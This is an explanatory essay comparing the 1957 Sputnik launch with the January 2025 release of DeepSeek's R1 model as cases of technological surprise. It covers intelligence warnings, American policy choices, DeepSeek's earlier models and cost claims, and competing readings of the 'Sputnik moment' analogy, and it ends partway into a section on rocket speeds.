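# Technological surprise and reactions to it, from Sputnik to DeepSeek

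## What happened in 1957 and 2025, and why are the two compared?

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, reaching orbit ahead of the United States, which had announced plans for its own satellite two years earlier. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a company in the Chinese city of Hangzhou, released R1, an artificial intelligence (AI) model that performed close to the best American ones at a far lower price. Both times, many Americans concluded that they had misjudged a rival. Within a week of R1's release, a well-known investor called it a "Sputnik moment" and a leading senator repeated the phrase in Congress. A "Sputnik moment" is an event that convinces a country that a rival has overtaken it, or soon will, and that it must mobilize.

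### Sputnik, 1955 to 1957

The American and Soviet satellite plans were officially scientific. They were part of the International Geophysical Year (IGY), a programme of worldwide research on the Earth that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. In October 1954 the IGY's governing body, at American prompting, called for the launch of scientific satellites during the programme. According to NASA's history of the period, the American government also had a military motive. In February 1955 a panel advising President Dwight Eisenhower on surprise attack recommended launching a small scientific satellite as early as possible. The launch was meant to establish "freedom of space", the principle that satellites may pass over foreign territory, which reconnaissance satellites would later need.

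Eisenhower's press secretary, James Hagerty, announced the American satellite on 29 July 1955. The formal text, in NASA's *Statement by James C. Hagerty*, presented the satellite as a contribution to the IGY whose data would benefit scientists of all nations. Four days later Leonid Sedov, who chaired a Soviet Academy of Sciences commission on spaceflight, told a press conference in Copenhagen that the world could expect a Soviet satellite "in the near future". The Soviet government's Military-Industrial Commission did not approve a satellite until 30 August.

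The two countries chose different kinds of rocket for their satellites, so a Soviet launch would reveal much more about Soviet missiles than an American launch would about American ones. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) can carry a nuclear warhead between continents. Its engines burn for a few minutes and throw the warhead above the atmosphere, where it coasts before falling towards a target thousands of kilometres away. A rocket that gives its payload somewhat more speed, about 8,000 metres per second, puts it into orbit instead. Sergei Korolev, whose design bureau was building the first Soviet ICBM, the R-7, had told his government in May 1954 that the R-7 could also launch a satellite. Such a launch would also demonstrate the missile. The Americans kept their missile and satellite programmes separate. A committee chose Project Vanguard, a Naval Research Laboratory plan with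 good scientific instruments and a rocket that had not yet been built, over an Army proposal based on the existing Redstone missile and an Air Force proposal that might have interfered with missile development.

Both programmes fell behind schedule. Korolev had promised a satellite of about a ton and a half, but suppliers delivered late and the R-7's engines gave too little thrust. In January 1957 he proposed starting with two "simple satellites" of about 100 kilograms each. He was hurrying partly because a mistaken report had persuaded him that an American missile test in September 1956 was a failed attempt to launch a satellite. The R-7 then failed three times in a row before it flew successfully on 21 August 1957. The Soviet news agency TASS made the test public on 26 August, by the CIA's dating. Its *Announcement of Soviet ICBM Test* (1957) stated that Soviet rockets could now reach any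 region of the globe without the help of bombers, which air defences could shoot down. Many people in the United States did not believe it.

Korolev moved the launch forward two days from 6 October because he feared that the Americans might launch during an IGY conference then under way in Washington. Pravda's *Announcement of the First Satellite* (1957) described a sphere 58 centimetres across, weighing 83.6 kilograms, which circled the Earth every hour and thirty-five minutes and carried two radio transmitters strong enough for amateurs to pick up. According to NASA, the satellite had already crossed the United States twice, unnoticed there, by the time Radio Moscow broke the news. The announcement reached Washington during a reception at the Soviet Embassy. Lloyd Berkner, the American geophysicist whose suggestion in 1950 had led to the IGY, called for quiet and congratulated his hosts.

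Sputnik 1's weight impressed specialists more than its radio signal did. An American military official at a congress in Barcelona told Aviation Week that an 18-pound satellite would mean the Soviets were ahead, and that a 180-pound one would scare him. Sputnik 1 weighed 184 pounds. According to NASA, many Americans took it as confirmation that the Soviet Union had a working ICBM, which the United States did not yet have. On 3 November the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 2, whose 508-kilogram payload included a dog, Laika. The first American attempt to reach orbit, with a Vanguard rocket, failed on 6 December. The Army launched the first American satellite, Explorer 1, on 31 January 1958.

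### DeepSeek, 2015 to 2025

DeepSeek began inside High-Flyer, Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, which was founded in 2015 and used computer models to predict market movements. WIRED's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI* traces the company back to the fund's research branch for deep learning, the technique behind modern AI. 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), a Chinese profile that includes an interview with Liang, described High-Flyer as the only one of China's top quantitative funds whose founders had not worked at an American or European fund.

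High-Flyer's stock of chips set it apart in AI. According to Fortune (2025), its team began building computing systems in 2019 from Nvidia graphics processors, the American chips on which most developers train AI models. *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek* (Ma, 2025) dates Liang's purchases of thousands of chips to 2021. The fund became one of the few Chinese companies with more than 10,000 high-end processors. People around Liang regarded the chip buying as a hobby, and he compared it to buying a piano, which one does because one can afford it and has people eager to play. He started DeepSeek in 2023.

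By then such purchases had become much harder. Since 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. These chip export controls, which Washington tightened several times, were meant to slow Chinese AI by limiting its computing power. They did not cover chips that Chinese firms already owned, and for a time Nvidia could still sell weaker versions designed to stay within the limits.

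R1 is a reasoning model, a language model trained to work through a problem in written steps before it answers. This helps most in mathematics and programming, where an early mistake ruins the result. In its release note, DeepSeek (2025) claimed that R1's performance in mathematics, code and reasoning was "on par" with that of o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT. DeepSeek credited large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Little of the training material needed labels written by people. DeepSeek had already let the public try a preview version of R1. *Reasoning Revealed*, an article on that preview, reported that it performed comparably to the preview of o1 on several tests and, unlike o1, showed users its reasoning steps.

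DeepSeek also published R1's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model responds. Anyone can download an open-weight model like this, run it on their own machines, test it and alter it. OpenAI kept the weights of its leading models private and sold access to the models. DeepSeek's licence allowed commercial use and distillation, which means training another model on R1's outputs. The company released six smaller models made this way. It also offered R1 over the internet, charging $2.19 per million tokens (words or fragments of words) of output.

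The stock market reacted a week later. DeepSeek's free app rose to the top of Apple's download chart, and on Monday 27 January investors sold American technology shares. Nvidia fell 17 percent that day. *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, attributes the fall to fear that developers would need fewer of Nvidia's chips.

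### What a technological surprise is

A technological surprise occurs when a rival shows a technical capability that others thought it lacked or would reach only later. Surprise depends on expectations as well as the achievement, so the same achievement can surprise one observer but not another. The National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026), a study for the US Army, likewise treats surprise as a mismatch between what people expect and what they experience.

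Specialists have not settled on one definition of technological surprise. Participants in a symposium that led to the National Academies' 2009 report *Avoiding Technology Surprise for Tomorrow's Warfighter* found no standard definition and worked with a list of four types from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The types are a major scientific breakthrough, the revelation of a rival's secret progress, progress faster than expected ("temporal surprise"), and a new use of existing means, such as airliners as weapons in September 2001. The 2026 study kept the list.

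For Sputnik and R1, it is more useful to ask whether people had been wrong about the capability's existence, its timing, or its cost.

People misjudge whether a capability exists when they think a rival cannot achieve it at all. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's briefing *Creating Capability Surprise* (2009) lists "Believed they were not up to it" among the reasons for past American surprises. The Diplomat's *China’s DeepSeek Is America’s AI Sputnik Moment* (2025) cites a saying in the technology business that Americans go from zero to one and the Chinese from one to a hundred, meaning that Americans invent and the Chinese commercialize. Anyone who held that view strictly would not have expected a Chinese laboratory near the front of AI research. The Soviet satellite is a less clear case because Moscow had announced it in 1955, though the doubts about the August missile test suggest that many Americans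 discounted Soviet announcements.

The same MIT briefing has a separate entry for surprise about timing, when people imagined a development but "thought it was years away". Sputnik surprised many Americans in this way because they knew of both satellite programmes and assumed theirs would be first. R1 similarly surprised observers who expected Chinese companies to build reasoning models eventually, but not so soon after OpenAI.

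The four types do not include cost, though the Department of Defense had noticed it. Its *Terms of Reference* (2008) for a study of "capability surprise" warned that rivals often manage without leading-edge science and sometimes at "a significant cost advantage". Cost seems to have played little part in the shock of Sputnik, where the startling number was the satellite's weight, but it was central to the shock of R1. Reason's *Is This New Chinese AI a 'Sputnik Moment'?* (2025) identified DeepSeek's claim to be much cheaper as the chief immediate threat to American models. The three errors can occur separately. For example, someone who had closely followed DeepSeek's earlier models might have expected R1 and still been startled by its price.

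A surprise also need not be important. A paper from the Hoover Institution calls a new capability a strategic surprise only if decision-makers did not expect it and it alters the balance of power, as the Soviet missiles in Cuba did in 1962. Lehman (2016), in *"Sputnik-like" Events*, a chapter written for an American nuclear weapons laboratory, similarly reserves the comparison with Sputnik for a single development that brings sudden awareness of a large risk, with no adequate response at hand. Lehman contrasts such events with dangers that grow by steps too small to prompt action. According to Lehman, experts had anticipated Sputnik 1, and it had no immediate military use. Lehman attributes its effect to what it seemed to portend, the confidence with which the United States had publicly promised to be first, and the American failures that followed. Lehman also says that analysts have no agreed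 threshold for calling an event "Sputnik-like". Candidates have included the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Stuxnet cyberattack and the Fukushima nuclear accident.

### How the phrase reached R1

American politicians had been invoking Sputnik for decades before DeepSeek, usually to argue for spending or reform at home. President Ronald Reagan did so in connection with *A Nation at Risk*, the 1983 report on American schools. The Conversation quotes him as saying that the country "was shaken" by Sputnik and responded by making mathematics, science and engineering education a priority. The report was about lagging test scores, and no single foreign achievement had prompted it.

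In his State of the Union address of 25 January 2011, President Barack Obama spoke of "our generation's Sputnik moment" and asked for investment in science, technology and education at a level unseen since the space race. Wang's *Sputnik Moments* links the speech to a severe recession and the economic rise of China and India. Again, the speech was not a response to a satellite or anything like one. General Mark Milley, the highest-ranking American officer, came closer to the original sense in 2021, when he called a Chinese test of a hypersonic missile "very close" to a Sputnik moment. William Hartung, a critic of military spending, rejected the comparison.

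Marc Andreessen, who had co-founded the browser company Netscape and by then ran one of Silicon Valley's largest venture capital firms, applied the phrase to R1 on Sunday 26 January 2025. His one-sentence post on X called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" and gave no reasons. Hetzner (2025), in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*, explained that investors had assumed that only a few rich American companies could compete in advanced AI, and that they would earn their money back by charging for closed models.

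Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, took up the phrase the next day. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Schumer (2025) told the Senate that "today's announcement from China" had been called AI's Sputnik moment for America, and that it showed why he had made AI a priority in the previous Congress. R1 was already a week old, so he was referring to the day of the market's reaction. *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts* develops the parallel. Schumer said that Sputnik had started a space race that America won, that DeepSeek had produced something "few could have imagined", and that a country that fell behind in AI would fall behind everywhere. He asked for legislation and investment by both parties, much as Reagan and Obama had used Sputnik to argue for better schools and more research.

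### Rival readings in early 2025

The commentators who discussed the comparison that winter disagreed about R1 and about what makes an event a Sputnik moment.

The columnist Fareed Zakaria, in *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment*, thought R1 was in some ways "a much bigger deal" than Sputnik. Sputnik set one government's space programme against another's, and few people at the time believed that the Soviet economy as a whole was technologically ahead of the American one. DeepSeek, a private company, had shown its ability cheaply and despite the chip export controls, in what Zakaria considers the most important technology of the future. He called it hubris for Americans to have assumed that money, chips and inventiveness would keep them well ahead. He acknowledged that outsiders did not know exactly what the model had cost, how far DeepSeek had relied on American models in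 training it, or whether the Chinese government had quietly helped.

Huw Roberts reached nearly the opposite conclusion for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?* defines a genuine Sputnik moment as one in which a rival surpasses American capabilities, and finds little sign of that in R1. Roberts argued that American export controls had not yet had their full effect, because DeepSeek had trained its models on Nvidia H800 chips bought before Washington extended the controls to them in October 2023. DeepSeek's founder had named access to chips as the company's biggest difficulty. Roberts added that Western companies already knew many of the techniques DeepSeek had used and, since the models were open, could copy the rest and use them with more computing power.

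Roberts did describe two ways a real Sputnik moment might come. Chinese companies might adopt cheap models across the economy faster than American ones did. Americans would then notice the gap slowly, without any single shock. Or Chinese scientists might succeed with a different approach to AI while American firms kept betting on ever larger models.

In the CSIS commentary, Yasir Atalan agreed that R1 was not yet a Sputnik moment. The Soviet Union had built Sputnik largely without American expertise or resources, he pointed out, whereas DeepSeek depended on American-designed chips, and the United States and China drew on each other's published research. There could also be only one first satellite, while AI developers continually overtake and copy one another. But he warned that the next Chinese breakthrough might be a Sputnik moment if the United States failed to invest in infrastructure,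 encourage open models and revise its export controls.

The British writer Kenan Malik (2025) argued in *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment* that the analogy revealed less about DeepSeek than about "American neuroses". He saw no technical advance in R1 over existing language models. He cited tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, in which DeepSeek's chatbot made false claims 30 percent of the time and gave no answer to 53 percent of questions, compared with 40 and 22 percent for ten leading chatbots. Malik thought R1 had changed the economics of AI, and with it the mystique that Silicon Valley had built around a technology supposedly open only to those with billions to spend. To support the charge of neurosis, he argued that if a group at an American university had built the same model, people would probably have celebrated it and there would have been no global tumult.

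*DeepSeek shrugs at Sputnik metaphor* (Zhou, 2025), an opinion column in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, reported how DeepSeek's own model answered a question about the comparison. The answer described the breakthrough as symbolically important and China as having risen from a "follower" to a "parallel runner", a more modest claim than Schumer's or Andreessen's.

Andrew Mayne, a former OpenAI employee, rejected the Sputnik comparison in a post on X reported by Reason, and called DeepSeek's R1 "a Buran moment" instead. Buran was the Soviet attempt to copy the American space shuttle, so the label implies that DeepSeek imitated something Americans had already built. The Reason article also quoted an unnamed industry insider who suspected, on circumstantial evidence, that part of DeepSeek's training data had come directly from other companies' models. Reason did not choose between the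 Sputnik and Buran comparisons, but expected the answer to be clear well before the end of the decade.

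## Who saw Sputnik and DeepSeek R1 coming?

Months before October 1957, the CIA told President Eisenhower that the Soviet Union could put a satellite into orbit that year. People could anticipate R1 from public information. DeepSeek released a series of models and technical papers during 2024, and some specialists who read the papers concluded that the company was very good.

The American government had what intelligence officers call strategic warning of Sputnik, which means knowing that a rival can do something, or is preparing to do it, within a broad period. It had almost no tactical warning, which means knowing the day or week.

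### The CIA's warnings about a Soviet satellite

In *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, Ryan and Keeley (2017) reconstruct the record from declassified documents. They wrote for the CIA's own journal and judge the episode a success for the agency, so their verdict deserves some skepticism. But they quote the documents at length, including several in which CIA officers complain about the quality of their own evidence.

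The earliest of these warnings came from Richard Bissell, a special assistant to the CIA's director. On 24 September 1954 he wrote to the agency's deputy director that launching a small satellite within three years was "almost certainly feasible" and that the United States and the Soviet Union were about equally capable of it. He wanted the United States to launch first, for the prestige. Sputnik flew ten days after those three years ended. In April 1955 Bissell pressed for a decision and called the Pentagon's progress towards one "little better than glacial".

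A decision followed within weeks, when the National Security Council (NSC), where the president meets his senior defence and foreign policy officials, took up NSC 5520, a paper dated 20 May 1955. Its text survives in the National Security Council's *Implications of the Soviet Earth Satellite for U. S. Security* (1957). NSC 5520 predicted "considerable prestige and psychological benefits" for whichever country launched first. It said that people would connect a satellite with intercontinental missiles, and that a Soviet first might weaken other countries' will to resist Communist threats. In an attached letter, Nelson Rockefeller, an adviser to Eisenhower, went further and called it "a race that we cannot afford to lose". The White House therefore had, more than two years before the launch, a fair description of how the world would react to Sputnik.

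In December 1955, US intelligence agencies wrote in a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), their agreed written judgement, that the Soviets were trying to launch a satellite as early as practicable and could have one with few instruments by 1958. The CIA's Office of Scientific Intelligence soon thought this too cautious. In January 1956 it told the Defense Department that the Soviets could launch in late 1956 or early 1957 if they cared enough about being first and spared no expense. That was too early, since Korolev's rocket was not ready. In the March 1957 NIE, the agencies judged that the Soviets could launch that year and expected them to make a major effort to be first.

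The details reaching the CIA were often misleading. In April 1956 it learned that Leonid Sedov, who had announced the Soviet satellite in Copenhagen, now thought it might not be ready during the IGY. A CIA memo suggested that either the Soviets had run into difficulties or Sedov wanted the Americans to stop hurrying. That August, analysts took a Soviet delegate's remark about American radar as the first clue to the launch site and concluded that it would be Kapustin Yar, an established missile range. The Soviets instead launched the satellite from Tyuratam, a newer range in Kazakhstan.

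By April 1957 analysts had new information that the Soviets were preparing to launch something, but they could not tell whether it would be a missile or a satellite. On 10 May Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, told Eisenhower that U-2 spy planes had found evidence of activity at Tyuratam. Better photographs might not have settled the question, because the Soviets used the same rocket, the R-7, for both.

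More hints arrived during the summer, but the analysts remained cautious. According to a later CIA summary of its declassified papers, the agency's scientific office reported in June that a launch was imminent. Dulles was much more guarded when he wrote to Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, on 5 July. He called the information on timing "very sketchy" and said his analysts would not put a probability on any date. He mentioned 17 September, the centenary of the birth of the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, as a possible launch date, but gave reasons to doubt it. According to NASA's *Korolev and Freedom of Space*, the officials who learned of this date apparently took little interest.

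On 17 July the CIA reported a Soviet scientist's remark, which proved correct, that the launch would come in September or October. But on 30 September, four days before the launch, it issued a report that suggested the satellite was not so close to being ready. A Soviet scientist at the IGY conference in Washington had declined to discuss the satellite because it was "still undergoing tests". According to NASA, a Soviet delegate named Poloskov dodged his hosts' questions about the date so deftly that the room roared with laughter.

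Even a well-placed spy could have given only two weeks' notice of the exact day. The Soviet launch commission did not choose 6 October until 20 September, and Korolev then brought the launch forward. This casts doubt on a story Ryan and Keeley retell about Eloise Page, who collected scientific intelligence for the CIA. She recalled years later that by May 1957 her unit had "everything there was to know", including a launch window from 20 September to 4 October. She said that Colonel Jack White, who headed the agency's missile division, refused to circulate it because it came from the Soviets, and he believed nothing they said. She bet him a case of champagne and won. Ryan and Keeley found no report before July that named those months, and in May the R-7 had yet to make a successful flight. Page may have remembered a Soviet plan as a fixed date, or a July report as a May one.

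On 10 October Dulles told the NSC that the launch had not come as a surprise. According to the minutes (National Security Council, 1957), he added that the agencies had expected the Soviets to be capable of it "any time after November 1957". That would have made Sputnik early, and it does not match the written estimates, so either Dulles or the note-taker probably made a mistake. Although officials had foreseen the satellite, Quarles conceded at the same meeting that the Soviets were better at long-range rocketry than the government had thought.

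In a 1958 review, the CIA recalled how proud it had been when the Soviets launched within the estimated year, but admitted, "Yet we had not predicted that the Soviets would launch a satellite." An analyst can estimate whether a rival is able to act by studying its engines, guidance and skilled people, but predicting that it will act also requires knowing what its leaders want and whether the work will stay on schedule. If the R-7 had failed in October and November, as it had earlier in the year, there might have been no satellite in 1957, and the March estimate would have been just as correct. An estimate of this kind gives a president little reason to change his plans, because it doesn't tell him whether the launch will happen.

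Herbert Scoville, who had written many of the satellite warnings, made a similar complaint to CIA trainees in 1961. His office had "guessed right, but still did not succeed", because it had too few hard facts to persuade anyone to act.

### Why Eisenhower stayed with Vanguard

The Council endorsed the satellite on 26 May 1955, provided that the programme stressed its peaceful purpose and did not delay ballistic missiles. Quarles, then the assistant secretary of defense for research, left the choice between a rocket that could be ready sooner and one that would take longer to eight scientists chaired by Homer Stewart of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. According to NASA's *Seeking Government Support for a Satellite Program*, none of them saw NSC 5520 or Rockefeller's letter, so the White House's best argument for speed did not reach them. Quarles's office told them to treat the satellite as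 a purely scientific project, and any launch before the end of 1958 would satisfy the IGY.

The vote was close. According to NASA's *Selecting a Satellite Plan*, three members preferred the Naval Research Laboratory's plan, which became Vanguard, and two preferred the Army's. Two more, who said they were not missile experts, joined the larger group. The eighth member was ill and was rumoured to favour the Army. His vote would have made it three to three, and the two who were not missile experts might then have chosen the Army's plan.

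The Army proposed launching a five-pound satellite on the Redstone, a missile that was already flying. The Navy laboratory offered a much heavier satellite with good instruments, and a radio system that could track it in any ordinary weather. Every member agreed that the Navy's instruments and tracking were better. The majority also thought the Navy's three-stage rocket would be more useful for later work in space and more reliable than the Army's four-stage rocket, which used clusters of small rockets for two of its stages. Stewart himself and Clifford Furnas, a university head, disagreed with the majority. They argued that the Redstone was more powerful and had fewer problems left to solve, while the Navy's design left almost no margin for error.

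General Leslie Simon protested for the Army on 15 August. He promised a first orbital flight in January 1957 and warned that the Soviets might be ready by then. Quarles sent the matter back to the committee. Milton Rosen, who led the Navy laboratory's case, had estimated that Vanguard would need thirty months. Under pressure from a competitor who promised eighteen, he accepted his contractor's figure of eighteen, though he did not believe it. The committee did believe it, so it thought the two plans about equally fast and confirmed its choice without knowingly accepting a year's delay for the sake of better science. Vanguard put its first satellite into orbit on 17 March 1958, thirty months after the programme officially began.

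Furnas later wrote that the members would have liked to put the Navy's satellite on the Army's rocket. They gave up the idea because they decided that "breaking the space barrier" would be easier than getting the services to cooperate. No service would lend people, money or even information to a project that brought credit to another.

Some historians have looked for a deeper reason in Eisenhower's wish to establish "freedom of space" for later reconnaissance satellites. Walter McDougall, in *The Heavens and the Earth* (1985), suggested that this aim favoured Vanguard because a research rocket looked more civilian than a missile. He also speculated that the administration knowingly risked letting the Soviets launch first, which would establish the same principle. Little evidence has emerged for the second idea, and the first is hard to reconcile with Quarles's actions. He was a leading advocate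 of freedom of space, yet in August 1955 he argued for launching the Navy's satellite on the Army's missile and nearly prevailed.

Freedom of space helps explain why Eisenhower wanted a satellite, and why coming second troubled him so little. Sputnik crossed dozens of countries, and none protested. According to NASA's *One Small Ball in the Air*, Quarles summed up a talk with the president on 8 October by saying that the Russians had "done us a good turn, unintentionally". Eisenhower then asked about a reconnaissance satellite.

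In May 1956 Eisenhower told the NSC that he had not been "notably enthusiastic" about the scientific satellite but could not back out after announcing it. A year later, with Vanguard's cost up from $20 million to $110 million, he complained that the scientists had "gold-plated" their instruments. He said the launch itself would bring the prestige, whatever the satellite carried. This was a good argument for the Army's five-pound satellite, but Eisenhower capped the budget and did not change the plan.

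### What DeepSeek released before R1

The first DeepSeek model to be widely noticed outside China was a code-writing system from November 2023. V2, released in May 2024, best foreshadowed R1's price. Johnston (2025), an analyst at 451 Research, credits it with an innovative design that made text generation faster and training cheaper.

V2 used two techniques. The first, a "mixture of experts", divides the model into many specialist parts and switches on only a few of them for each piece of text, so the model can be large without all of it running at once. The second, which DeepSeek developed, compresses the running store a language model keeps of what it has already read and written. With long texts, this store takes up much of a chip's memory. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of DeepSeek*, V2 cost 42.5 percent less to train than the company's previous model, its store was 93.3 percent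 smaller, and it generated text up to 5.76 times as fast. When a chip can serve several times as many customers, the cost of serving each one is much lower.

DeepSeek passed the saving on, charging one yuan (about 14 US cents) per million input tokens and two yuan per million output tokens. Liang Wenfeng said that V2 set off a price war with ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and the start-up Zhipu, according to Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*. Within weeks, some of these companies had cut prices by more than 90 percent or made their smaller models free. People in the Chinese industry therefore knew eight months before R1 that DeepSeek could undercut much richer rivals.

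A few Western specialists noticed too. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, wrote about V2 within days and admired its engineering and price. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter that Chinese models would become a force in the world, as Chinese drones and electric cars had. DeepSeek still trailed the leading models. In July, an improved V2 was eleventh on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers.

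That month Liang gave a long interview to the Chinese news site 36Kr. As Mok summarizes it, Liang thought Chinese companies had grown used to following others, and that they lacked confidence and the ability to organize talented people more than they lacked money. He wanted DeepSeek to invent new model designs, and his long-term aim was AI that could learn any task a person can. The American newsletter ChinaTalk published an English translation in November, so his ambition was also public.

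The closest thing to tactical warning came on 20 November 2024, when DeepSeek opened R1-Lite-Preview to the public. It was DeepSeek's answer to the preview of o1 that OpenAI had released a little over two months earlier. DeepSeek promised that open models and paid access for developers were coming "soon" but, like Sedov in 1955, gave no date.

DeepSeek released V3, the general-purpose model on which it built R1, on 26 December. According to its technical report, DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, and renting them for the final run would have cost under $6 million, the figure that caused so much trouble in January. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote on X the same day that DeepSeek had made a frontier-grade model on "a joke of a budget". Nvidia's investors did not react for another month. Johnston describes the response to V3 as "delayed but market-altering", since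 investors understood how efficient it was only after R1 and the popular app drew their attention to it.

Johnston was writing in February 2025, when the pattern was easy to see. He calls it a mistake to treat DeepSeek's success as a sudden shift in AI leadership, because Chinese laboratories had been improving for some time. His examples are video generators from Kuaishou, Tencent, MiniMax and others. These were evidence of general research strength, but generating video is quite different from mathematical reasoning, so they were not grounds for expecting a rival to o1.

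### The two-year lead

Well-informed people gave much more comfortable assessments in 2024. In April Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, said that China was possibly two years behind the leading American companies. In May Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, put the American lead at two or three years, which he called an eternity in his field. In his July interview, Liang mentioned the usual talk of a gap of one or two years, but said the real gap was between originality and imitation.

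If Schmidt's estimate had held, a Chinese answer to the o1 preview would have arrived in late 2026 at the earliest. It arrived in November 2024, two months after the preview. The comparison is a little unfair to him because, as Johnston points out, American laboratories have usually gone further in private than their public models show. OpenAI had probably been working on o1 for a good while before September. But allowing for that widens the gap to perhaps a year, which is still less than the two or three years Schmidt estimated.

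Schmidt changed his mind before most people had heard of DeepSeek. In an ABC interview on 15 December 2024, he said that he used to think the United States was a couple of years ahead, but that China had caught up remarkably in the previous six months. He named DeepSeek as an example. DeepSeek released V3 eleven days after the interview and R1 more than a month after it.

Confidence in the American lead rested on several beliefs that supported one another. Johnston lists four: that the United States would lead and its policies would keep it there, that progress required ever larger models, that chips would stay scarce, and that only a few companies could afford to compete. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expressed the last of these in India in 2023, when he said it was "hopeless" for a team with $10 million to compete with his company in training such models. Over the next year or so, Inflection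 AI, Character and Germany's Aleph Alpha all gave up trying to keep pace, which seemed to prove him right. DeepSeek does not clearly refute him, because High-Flyer's stock of chips made it far better equipped than the teams he was discussing. The mistake was to assume that every outsider was as poorly equipped as those teams.

The forecasters' claims about computing power were better supported. Mok, citing ChinaTalk, reports that DeepSeek estimated its own disadvantage at a factor of four. Many people inferred from the shortage of chips that Chinese models must be years behind. DeepSeek's papers from V2 onwards explained in detail how the company was getting around part of the shortage.

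### Theories of surprise

Scholars of intelligence have mostly studied military attacks, and their theories fit Sputnik and DeepSeek R1 unevenly. The classic study, Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), found that American officials in 1941 had plenty of evidence of a coming Japanese attack. They missed it because the true signs, which she called signals, lay among many irrelevant or contradictory ones, which she called noise. The signals look obvious afterwards because people then know which signs were true.

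The CIA's summer of 1957 fits her description well. The remark about September or October was a signal and the report that the satellite was still in testing was noise, but they looked alike on paper because each came from a Soviet scientist talking to a foreigner. Noise did not prevent the agencies from agreeing, correctly, on the larger question, that the Soviets could launch that year.

A busy investor also had no obvious reason to single out DeepSeek's V2. Chinese companies had released more than a hundred language models by 2024, and developers everywhere publish the test results that make their models look good. Yet DeepSeek's claims were far easier to check than Sedov's. Anyone with enough computing power could download V3 and test it, while nobody outside the Soviet Union could inspect the R-7.

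Richard Betts's "Surprise Despite Warning" (1980) places the main failure later in the process, in how leaders respond to warnings. It argues that intelligence services usually do give some warning of an attack, but leaders doubt it, wait for confirmation, or are reluctant to mobilize for what may be a false alarm. Eisenhower was likewise warned and did not speed up the American satellite program, but this was because he put a low value on being first, not because he doubted the CIA. His staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, recalled him saying that he had been worrying about a Soviet satellite launch for three years or more. Ryan and Keeley doubt that firmer evidence would have changed his mind, and his record in the NSC supports them. If he made an error, it was in judging how other people would react, which NSC 5520 had predicted more accurately.

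Betts's point about the harm false alarms do applies better to the stock market. An investor who sold Nvidia after reading the V2 paper in May 2024 would have missed a gain, because even after the fall of January 2025, eight months later, the shares were worth more than when V2 came out.

Michael Handel's "Technological Surprise in War" (1987) defines technological surprise as the one-sided advantage a country gains by using a new weapon, or a known one in a new way, against an enemy who does not know of it or has no counter ready. Neither Sputnik nor R1 would qualify. Sputnik was not a weapon, and the American government knew it was coming. DeepSeek gave R1 away, so its rivals could study the model the same week. Handel's definition suits radar or the first tanks, where most of the advantage came from secrecy before use, whereas Moscow and DeepSeek both gained from publicity.

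The distinction between strategic and tactical warning also comes from the study of attacks, where a few days' notice lets a commander disperse aircraft or put troops on alert. A few days' notice of Sputnik or R1 would not have allowed much of a response. The United States would have had to choose another rocket in 1955 or soon after to beat Sputnik, and an American company would have needed months of engineering to match R1's price. The CIA's decision after Sputnik to collect more specific information made sense for missiles, but learning the exact launch date in September 1957 would mainly have helped the White House prepare a press statement.

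The public received little of the warning about Sputnik, because the estimates and the U-2 evidence were secret. Dulles said that the CIA had kept some senior members of Congress informed, and Senator Richard Russell, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, confirmed it. But according to a CIA memo from January 1958, there was no record that the agency had mentioned its satellite estimate in eight missile briefings to two congressional committees. The Soviet announcements were public, and the Eisenhower Library's *Sputnik and Space Race* lists a news release about the Soviet plans that the National Academy of Sciences proposed in June 1957. Ordinary readers still lacked a reason to believe Moscow, because the government would not share its evidence.

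In 2024 the main evidence, DeepSeek's papers and models, was public rather than held back by a government. The few outsiders who vouched for them, such as Clark and Karpathy, also did so in public, but their readers were mostly other specialists. Similarly, on the morning of 4 October 1957, the day Sputnik was launched, the New York Times ran a front-page story about a Soviet scientist's briefing on his country's IGY rockets, but the story did not mention a satellite.

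## What did Sputnik show about Soviet missiles, and what was misjudged?

Sputnik 1 showed that the Soviet Union had a rocket powerful enough to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States, but not that the rocket was ready for war or that the Soviets had many of them. From December 1957, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of ICBMs within a few years, but in mid-1961 it had four launchers. The estimates contributed to the "missile gap", the mistaken American belief that the Soviet Union had, or would soon have, many more ICBMs than the United States.

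### From a satellite to a missile

The speed a warhead needs depends on the distance to its target. Ignoring air resistance, the minimum is about 6,400 metres per second for 6,500 kilometres, the length of the Soviet test range from Tyuratam to the Kamchatka Peninsula. It rises to about 7,200 metres per second for 10,200 kilometres, far enough to reach every important American target from well-placed Soviet sites. Sputnik 1 entered orbit at about 8,000 metres per second.

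A rocket gains speed by throwing its exhaust backwards. Without gravity and air, the gain follows a simple formula, in which "ln" is the natural logarithm:

speed gained = exhaust speed × ln (mass at ignition ÷ mass when the engines stop)

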